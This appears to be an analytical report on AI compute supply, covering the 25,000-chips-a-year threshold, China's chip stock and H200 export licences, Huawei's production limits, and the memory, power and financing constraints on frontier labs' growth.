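The 2026 row assumes another 25,000 chips as fast as the GB200.

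This calculation favors the estimate in two ways. It counts every chip as soon as the lab buys it, while the figures for OpenAI cover only working chips. It also assumes the lab buys the newest chips each year, although Grunewald and Aird's threshold allowed for either of the two latest generations. If the lab bought A100s in 2023 and 2024 and Hoppers in 2025, the total would be only about 41,000 H100e.

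Even 113,000 H100e is less than a fifth of SpaceXAI's 635,000, the smallest of the leading American fleets at the end of 2025. A lab buying a constant number of chips each year would have needed about 140,000 a year to match SpaceXAI and about 385,000 a year to match OpenAI.

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, about as much computing power as one OpenAI-sized lab has. That is more than 80 times the 2023 estimate of 25,000 chips a year, although the IFP figure is for a whole fleet rather than a year's purchases.

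### Enough to follow

The estimate holds up much better for a lab willing to trail the frontier. Z.ai was nine or ten months behind in 2025, after doing its research on an average of about 12,000 H100e between mid-2024 and mid-2025. A lab that bought 25,000 chips a year in 2023 and 2024 would have had 50,000 by the end of 2024, halfway through that period. It could have matched Z.ai's research computing by buying 6,000 H100s in each of those two years.

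Few of the real followers could have afforded 25,000 chips a year. A forum post, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, puts the cost of a system with 100,000 H100s at $5 billion to $7 billion. At that price, 25,000 would cost $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion. Z.ai, by comparison, spent $216 million on research computing in a year. Renting spreads the cost over several years, but the gap is still large.

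Followers need more chips now than they did then. A lab six months behind at the end of 2026 probably needs 21,000 to 69,000 H100e for research, or five times as many if the leaders' largest training runs are five times bigger than assumed. With 177,000 H100e, the lab would have more than enough in the first case, but in the second its fleet would be in the lower half of the range. The lab would also need chips to serve its customers. DeepSeek's order of Huawei chips for inference comes to about 81,000 H100e, almost half of such a fleet.

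The five years end in late 2028, so it's too early to know whether the estimate held up. If chips become 1.41 times faster each year after 2026, as the chips used in frontier training have since 2018, a lab that buys 25,000 a year would have about 390,000 H100e at the end of 2028. If the hardware in a frontier run keeps growing about 2.4 times a year, the follower would need 120,000 to 400,000 H100e by then, so 25,000 chips a year might be just enough for the full five years. It would fall well short if the leaders' runs are already five times larger than assumed.

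### Enough to train one large model

The estimate held up for single training runs until about 2024. At 40% utilization, 25,000 H100s could do the computation for GPT-4's training in 25 days. Llama 3.1 405B took 16,000 H100s in 2024, and xAI trained Grok 2 that year on 20,000 rented from Oracle, according to Epoch AI.

But the largest training runs were already using more than 25,000 chips. GPT-4.5 probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in 2024. *Musings on AI Companies* describes frontier training systems as having 100,000 H100s in 2024 and 100,000 chips in GB200 racks in 2025. At 25,000 chips a year, a lab would take four years to assemble one such system, and by then many of its chips would be out of date.

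The lab could still have done a run the size of Grok 4's by using all its chips. At 40% utilization, 113,000 H100e would take about 130 days to perform 5×10^26 FLOP, which would leave no capacity for experiments or customers. By the end of 2026, its 177,000 H100e would need about 170 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs have kept growing at the historical rate, the lab would need more than two years to match one.

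### What the estimate left out

Grunewald and Aird used the size of one training run to estimate how many chips a lab needs in a year. This leaves out the chips used for experiments and for serving customers, and ignores growth in rivals' chip stocks.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was about 15 times as large as that of a lab buying 25,000 chips a year. It was already about four times as large at the end of 2023. Over the next two years, OpenAI's fleet grew 17-fold while the other lab's would have grown 4.5-fold, which widened the gap by another factor of almost four. Leaving out experiments and customers therefore mattered about as much as leaving out growth. The split is rough because OpenAI's 2023 figure comes from a power total rounded to 0.2 GW, so the initial gap could be anything from threefold to fivefold.

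The way OpenAI divided its computing in 2024 can account for the initial gap. GPT-4's training run used as many chip-hours as 6,200 chips provide in a year. If final training runs took 10% of research computing, and research took 74% of all computing, the fleet would average about 83,000 chips over the year. If the fleet quadrupled during that year, it would end with about 154,000. That is between the roughly 138,000 H100s and 216,000 A100s that OpenAI's 0.2 GW could have powered, so the estimate is reasonable even though the shares come from a later year.

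None of this was easy to see in 2023, since OpenAI published its power figures in 2025 and good estimates of how labs divide their computing came later still. But Grunewald and Aird's forecast of chip production implied a larger number. They equated 200,000 chips with about 4% of the advanced AI chips they expected the world to make in 2025, which implies a total of five million. Nvidia was expected to ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023, according to CNAS. So 25,000 chips would be about 4.5% of the H100s shipped in 2023, but 0.5% of all advanced AI chips made in 2025. To keep a 4.5% share, a lab would have needed roughly 225,000 chips in 2025. That is more than the 170,000 or so that SpaceXAI added to its own data centers that year and about a third of what OpenAI added.

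### Setting a threshold that lasts

A chip threshold needs to specify how fast the chips are, when the figure applies and what the lab is trying to do. "25,000 chips a year" specifies none of these. A more specific claim, that about 25,000 A100s were enough to train GPT-4 in roughly three months, would still be reasonable today if the outside estimate of GPT-4's chips is right.

The standard determines whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. To stop a lab from matching the leaders, officials could allow it more chips each year, because the leaders keep adding them. They would have to allow fewer over time if the goal were to stop it from training a model as large as GPT-4, because newer chips are faster. At 40% utilization, a 90-day run of that size takes about 6,800 H100s or 2,700 GB200s. Better training methods lower the number further if officials care about the model's abilities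 rather than its size. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, about 100 GB200s would be enough after three years.

CNAS proposed random inspections of exported chips to detect the loss of 10,000 chips, the size of one large training cluster, with 90% confidence in any six-month period. With a million chips abroad, that would take about 500 inspections a year. With ten million abroad and the same target, it would take about 5,000, because the missing chips would be a tenth as large a share of the total. Raising the target to 100,000 chips would bring the number back to about 500. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a Chinese lab from catching up with the leaders, but not if 10,000 chips are enough to train a dangerous model.

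American officials faced the same choice in 2026. In March they were considering limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's similar MI325 chips counting towards the limit (Bloomberg, *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer*, 2026). By May the United States had issued licenses with that limit (The Next Web, *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*). By August the allowance was reportedly as high as 100,000 per company, with most of the chips required to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

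The 75,000 limit is for a specific chip, the H200, so it converts directly to 75,000 H100e. That was about 4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so it would do little to help a company overtake the leaders. But it is more than the 21,000 to 69,000 H100e that a lab six months behind probably needs for research. In 90 days at 40% utilization, 75,000 H200s could perform 2.3×10^26 FLOP, 11 times as much as GPT-4's training took. Whether the limit is strict enough therefore depends on what officials want to prevent.

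The limit has little effect for now. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

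## How many frontier labs could China's chip supply support?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e, including chips rented abroad, which was 1.6 times OpenAI's fleet. China's total may reach 4.5 million by the end of 2026, but OpenAI alone will probably have more than that. China's supply could then support at most one leading lab, and only if that lab got nearly all the chips. Alternatively, it could support at least five labs that stay about six months behind the frontier.

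### What China had at the end of 2025

The most complete count is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis from spring 2026. The first part adds up four sources:

| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
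| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The legal imports came to almost two million chips, but three-quarters of them were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, though its fast memory makes it much better at inference than that rating suggests.

Huawei accounted for more than three-quarters of the computing power in the Chinese-made chips. Each of its 910Cs counts as 0.77 H100e here, which may be too generous. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire's December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

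Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate for smuggled chips of 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of that arrived in 2025. The two estimates are closer in physical chips, at 378,000 and 466,000. Epoch AI assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which raises its total in H100e. Both estimates build on an earlier CNAS figure of about 140,000 chips for 2024, so they aren't fully independent. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e, and nobody knows how much smuggling they miss. With Epoch AI's figure, China's total would be about 3 million H100e instead of 2.8 million.

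Rented capacity is the largest source and the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk added up plausible sizes for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allowed for unreported ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e that American chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025, which puts an upper limit on what China rents. ChinaTalk's central figure would be about 11% of that limit.

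For large training runs on rented chips, the size of each rented cluster is probably a more important limit than the time data takes to travel between China and the data center. ChinaTalk cites this delay in doubting that Chinese labs can use rented chips for such runs, but it matters little if the whole run stays at one site, because the chips exchange results with one another and not with China.

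### Do ChinaTalk's two totals confirm each other?

In the second part of the analysis, ChinaTalk estimated how many chips China would need for all the AI work it does. Serving chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If the chips that do this work are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them. Training adds a pool of 128,000. Finally, ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve:

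(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

The two parts were prepared separately and their results compared only at the end, so the estimates are independent in that sense. The second part gives the supply total as 2.7 million, a little below the first part's figure. The agreement between the estimates is weak evidence, though, because the result depends so heavily on the 20%. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. ChinaTalk based the 20% on conversations and common estimates, not measurements.

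The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. If 20% is the share of all chips that are working, the calculation should divide the number of working chips by 20%, not a total that already includes idle ones. ChinaTalk estimates that China's training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year, which would keep an average of 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 for inference and dividing by 20% gives only about 1.4 million H100e.

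However, the training figure looks much too low. At $2 an hour, the research spending of Z.ai and MiniMax alone would pay for about 180 million chip-hours a year, or 60% of ChinaTalk's total for the whole country, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are all far larger. The chip count is the better guide, although its range is wide too.

### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimates.

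Memory limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than processors do. An AI chip contains one or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they used all their advanced capacity for them. Huawei's latest chips need two processor dies each, so that would be enough for many times its actual output. But Chinese companies have only begun to make HBM in quantity.

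Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how few of the chips depend on Chinese-made HBM:

| Type of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese-made HBM come to only about 120,000 H100e. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before American restrictions took effect around the end of 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips use no HBM. Their slower memory is good enough for processing prompts but less suitable for generating answers.

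If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and that Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Together, these make a gap of almost 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11 times, but Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the overall gap will still be about 100 times.

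Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be a huge increase, but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei is also learning to stack processor dies, starting with smartphone chips in 2026, and plans to do the same in its AI chips from 2030. By 2031, it aims to use stacking to fit as many transistors into a given area as the most advanced factories plan to fit in a single layer in 2029. Nvidia should have stacked chips by 2028, using better dies. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

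Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In December 2025, McGuire used 800,000 chips as a deliberately aggressive assumption for Huawei's output that year, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000. Even on these aggressive assumptions, McGuire estimated Huawei's output at only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

### H200s the United States licensed and China didn't get

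In January 2026, the United States began reviewing license applications for H200 exports to China case by case, under a rule that limits exports to half the volume of the same chips that goes to American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that this could permit between 787,000 and one million H200s, or about four times the computing power that China could make itself in 2026. By Epoch AI's later estimate, a million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's output alone.

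American officials approved almost as many chips as IFP thought possible. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licenses, approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records list these chips as "Approved, not shipped".

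Few of the chips arrived. In April, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had no revenue from H200 sales to China, according to the blog AI Central. Deliveries were still negligible in July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, according to James. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 H200s.

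The Chinese government held back most of the rest. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $27,000 apiece, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $16 billion, so most of them can't be part of the sales Nvidia reported for that quarter.

China's rented capacity is now less secure too. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to American chips in overseas data centers. It requires data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, and it adds license requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the rule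 as blocking Chinese AI companies from remote access, which would be much stricter than requiring data centers to identify them. If China lost all its rented capacity, its total capacity would fall by more than a third.

### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2023 estimate of 25,000 chips a year, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Each B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems, equals 2.53 H100e, so this is 810,000 H100e, with a range of 380,000 to 1.5 million. The forecast excludes rented chips.

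| Source | Forecast, H100e | Later evidence, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | about 490,000 | about 90,000 |
| Huawei's domestic output | about 200,000 | about 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | about 120,000 | unknown |
| Total | about 810,000 | at least 970,000 |

Grunewald's forecast of the total was reasonable, but the forecast mix of chips was badly wrong. China got far fewer H200s than Grunewald expected, and Huawei made up for the shortfall. Most of Huawei's output uses stockpiled memory or has no HBM, so a forecast based on Chinese-made HBM would have missed it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 880,000 figure counts the chips Huawei will make in 2026, and some of those won't reach customers until 2027.

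### How many labs is that?

China's supply in 2026 is roughly 1.7 million H100e. Huawei provides 880,000 of that. Other Chinese companies add about 220,000 if Huawei makes 80% of the country's AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes. The rest is about 90,000 licensed H200s and, if smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, perhaps 480,000 H100e of smuggled chips. OpenAI alone would have to add about 3.3 to 5.3 million H100e in 2026 to reach the 5 to 7 million forecast for year-end.

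Adding 1.7 million to the 2.8 million at the end of 2025 gives about 4.5 million, if rented capacity stays the same. The true figure could be from 3 to 7 million. The low end combines the bottom of ChinaTalk's range with no smuggling in 2026, and the high end combines the top of that range with the release of the H200s in Hong Kong.

AI labs can't have all of these chips, because recommendation systems, surveillance and ordinary businesses need some of them. The five leading American labs probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, so the last column is based on Chinese labs getting half of China's chips.

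| Standard at the end of 2026 | H100e per lab | Labs, if they get every chip | Labs, if they get half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match OpenAI's fleet | 5 to 7 million | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Compete with two-thirds of OpenAI's fleet | 3.3 to 4.7 million | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Stay about six months behind | 100,000 to 430,000 | 10 to 45 | 5 to 22 |
| Train one model with 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 325,000 | 14 | 7 |

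China's supply falls short of the first standard because American labs are growing so fast. It could have matched 1.6 OpenAI fleets at the end of 2025, but even after growing by 60% in a year, it can match less than one.

For a lab that follows the leaders, the table includes the chips needed for research plus 81,000 H100e to serve customers, which is the size of DeepSeek's planned Huawei order. The upper figure assumes that the leaders' largest training runs use 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even then, China has enough chips for several such labs, so their number may depend more on money, talent and how companies divide the chips than on the national total.

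The last row is too optimistic, because many of these chips are poor for training. Chinese labs still do most of their large training runs on Nvidia hardware. Excluding H20s, the mainland had about 220,000 H100e of legally imported Nvidia chips and 660,000 H100e of smuggled ones at the end of 2025. The new H200s bring the total to about 970,000 H100e, spread across many owners. Together, these chips would be enough for three runs of 10^27 FLOP at a time, but not for one run at the top of the historical trend, which would take 1.6 million H100e.

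### One lab's chips or the country's total?

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether one lab has enough to match the largest American training runs. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. CSIS thought China could already match clusters of 100,000 GPUs and might manage up to a million.

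If one lab had the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, its fleet would be almost as large as SpaceXAI's was at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 49 days. If ten companies split the chips evenly, each would have a fleet of 60,000, which would suit a lab that follows the frontier.

The H200 licenses approved so far are split among many buyers, including 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent's share would be less than a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and the companies actually received far fewer chips than the licenses allowed.

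The Chinese government could force companies to pool their chips. CSIS points to a national computing network, launched in 2022, that aimed for 300 exaflops (3×10^20 FLOP/s) by 2025, with 60% of that capacity in designated hubs. But that equals only about 150,000 H100s if the target is for 8-bit operations, or 300,000 if it is for 16-bit operations. A network of distant sites would also suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining.

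China's total chip supply also matters because it limits how many chips any one lab can have. McGuire considered a scenario in which China bought three million H200s in 2026 and four companies split them equally. Each would get 750,000, enough for a data center almost three times the size of the largest one operating at the time. With that many chips, China wouldn't have to concentrate its supply in one company.

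Second, a country needs chips to use AI as well as to develop it. ChinaTalk estimates that business customers take about a fifth of China's inference capacity, and considers a scenario in which inference grows fivefold in 2026. If chips were busy 55% of the time, that much inference would require about 2.2 million H100e, almost half of China's likely total. If a government gave most of the chips to one lab, its companies would be short of them.

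CSIS's argument is stronger for a single training run than for a lab that has to keep up for years. CSIS expects that assembling chips from many sources will fail once a frontier run needs millions of them, which it thought could happen by 2030. A leading lab's whole fleet, including the chips used for experiments and for serving customers, is already that large.

### The dispute over export controls

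Supporters of export controls say computing power is the United States' one clear advantage in AI. McGuire argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. IFP also says Chinese labs could use H200s to build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones, at roughly 50% higher cost.

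Making H200s for China can also leave American companies with fewer chips, because the H200 uses the same scarce type of memory as Nvidia's faster B200. According to IFP, making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This applies to new production, and IFP found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s would leave American buyers short.

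Critics worry that the controls will hurt the American chip industry. In April 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The more serious concern is software. Nvidia's software is so good partly because leading labs push it to its limits and expose its weaknesses. Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei if they have to use its chips. Controls that slow China now would then help it build a stronger competitor to Nvidia.

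Critics can also point out that Chinese labs have stayed about six months behind despite the controls, and that the chips already in China are enough for several of them to continue. If the purpose is to keep China from having capable AI at all, the controls have failed. They have done much better at limiting the number of Chinese labs that can compete for the lead, which is at most one by the end of 2026.

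However, selling H200s may not keep China dependent on Nvidia, as critics of the controls hope it will. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate within China in which many people accept that imported chips are useful but fear relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off at any time. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to import H20s was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. The United States then approved better chips, and China restricted those too. In 2026, the Chinese government kept more licensed H200s out of the mainland than it let in.

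## How long can the requirement keep growing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep quadrupling their fleets until about 2028 to 2030 by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production, which has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Their growth will probably slow sooner, because factories can't make chips fast enough and cloud companies plan to raise their spending more slowly in 2027.

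### The world's stock of chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI's total covers the five largest chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

Most of this capacity was new. Epoch AI's January 2026 figures for individual chips add up to 2.7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2025, 3.0 million in the second and 3.9 million in the third. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the fourth quarter, or 65.5% of the total, so all companies together sold about 4.5 million. That makes about 14 million for the year, or slightly less because Epoch AI later lowered its Trainium estimate.

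No total for 2026 has been published, but two rough calculations give similar results. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If they kept growing at that rate from 4.5 million H100e, sales for 2026 would total about 33 million. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output, 23 million H100e, implies about 35 million for all companies if Nvidia's share hasn't changed. Epoch AI sees weak signs of a recent slowdown, though this could be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not entered its sales figures by July.

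| H100e | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | about 53 million |
| Running, if installation takes one quarter | 16 million | about 42 million |
| Running, if installation takes two quarters | 12 million | about 33 million |

The five leading labs had fleets totaling about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the running stock assuming a one-quarter lag, or 51% assuming a two-quarter lag. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% to 24%. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and recommender systems used much of the rest.

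### How fast could two labs use up the headroom?

In May 2026, Epoch AI pointed out that the leading labs can outgrow the chip industry only while other users still have chips for them to take over. If the labs' fleets grow by a factor g each year and the world's stock by a factor w, then

share after t years = starting share × (g ÷ w)^t,

and the share doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(g ÷ w) years. In Epoch AI's example, two labs start with 20%, quadruple their fleets every year, and the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five.

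| Labs' growth | World's growth | Share doubles in | 20% becomes 50% in | 20% becomes 80% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 4× | 2× | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 5× | 3× | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 years | 5.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 3× | 3× | never | never | never |

The result depends heavily on the world's growth rate. Lowering that rate from 3 to 2.5 times a year shortens the time to reach 80% by almost two years. The lower rate is closer to recent sales growth.

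Two labs may never get near 80% of the world's AI computing capacity, because Google and Meta own about a third of it and need much of that for their own models, search and advertising. If the practical limit is about half, labs that keep quadrupling will reach it between late 2027 and early 2029.

The labs don't seem to have used up much of their room to grow in 2026. If OpenAI reaches the 5 to 7 million H100e that outsiders forecast, and Anthropic grows 2 to 3.5 times, they will end the year with 7.4 to 11.2 million together. That is 18% to 27% of the roughly 42 million that would be running with a one-quarter lag, compared with 18% a year earlier. If both had quadrupled, the formula would give about 28%. Judging by spending, growth also looks slightly slower than in Epoch AI's example, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that computing spending is growing fourfold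 a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

### Growing only as fast as production

Once the labs run out of chips to take from other users, they can keep quadrupling only if the whole industry does. The spending this takes is easy to work out:

growth in spending = growth in capacity ÷ yearly gain in computing per dollar.

If computing power per dollar improves by about 30% a year, fourfold yearly growth in computing power requires spending to rise 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1, times a year. Epoch AI suggests that AI capital spending could be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At that growth rate, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so spending in 2029 would equal about 9% of today's output.

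### Packaging, memory and processors

Spending more money can't quickly increase the supply of AI chips. Each chip needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins them into one unit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. These companies could get more processors by outbidding smartphone companies, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM and packaging.

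Packaging has since become less of a problem. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the dies) a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. But there are still shortages. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging.

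Processor wafers have become scarcer. The newest chips, including Rubin and Google's TPUv7, all use TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines. SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, estimates that AI will use about 60% of those lines' output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That leaves little output to shift to AI, so from 2028, making more AI chips will require more factories, which take two to four years to build. TSMC has been cautious about building them because it would bear the cost if AI demand collapsed, and it invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

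Memory supply may take longer to expand. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and each new generation of AI chip uses more of it. HBM now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three main suppliers, are building factories that aren't expected to reach mass production before 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. Memory companies profit from high prices, so they have an interest in predicting a long shortage, but they are also slow to expand because many past booms ended in bankruptcies.

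### Electric power

CNAS describes data center power as the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and it remains a serious one. At the GB200's power draw, 33 million H100e would need about 27 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone, though newer chips need less power for the same work.

Epoch AI finds that chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, roughly as fast as they become more cost-effective. Each dollar therefore buys chips that need about as much power as before, so if spending on chips grows by 60%, the power the new chips need also grows by about 60%.

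Shortages of power and chips can also worsen each other. A company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. There may then be too few chips when more power becomes available.

### Money

TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, will spend $957 billion on capital investments in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, a further 60% increase, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to more expensive components, so not all of it buys more chips.

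Other forecasts are lower or cover different spending. Goldman Sachs expects the five largest American cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. The market research firm IDC expects AI infrastructure investment to grow from $318 billion in 2025 to over $1 trillion only by 2029, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is about a third more each year.

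The cloud companies can no longer fund much more growth in capital spending from what they earn. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, selling shares or higher revenue.

Goldman Sachs estimates that the companies need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue to break even. OpenAI had passed $25 billion a year by February 2026 and Anthropic $47 billion by May, together about a quarter of that amount. Their sales could close the gap within a few years, but only if they keep growing at close to the recent rate.

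Lenders seem willing to bet on that. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion of TPU debt has no such protection, ranks behind the rest for repayment and pays 8.5%.

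Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is reasonable for 2026 and 2027, but it is less clear that borrowing guaranteed by suppliers can keep growing. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At a similar price, that would take up to about $700 billion of debt for the computing systems alone. If AI revenue disappointed, the suppliers guaranteeing that debt would be in trouble at the same time as their customers.

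### Which limit binds now?

In late 2026 the main limit is the production of chips, particularly memory and advanced processors. CNAS reached this conclusion in May, and Epoch AI's November overview still describes supply as falling short of demand. CNAS lists processor wafers among the tightest constraints, while Epoch AI considers HBM perhaps the tightest as of late 2025. Rental prices also suggest a shortage, since the price of renting an old H100 normally falls every year but rose in 2026.

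The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cites an estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt and puts the investment needed by 2030 at about $7 trillion. These three companies can't draw on profits like Google's or Microsoft's, so they may well run out of money first. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025. Each company could be right about its own situation, because its tightest constraint depends on what it has already secured.

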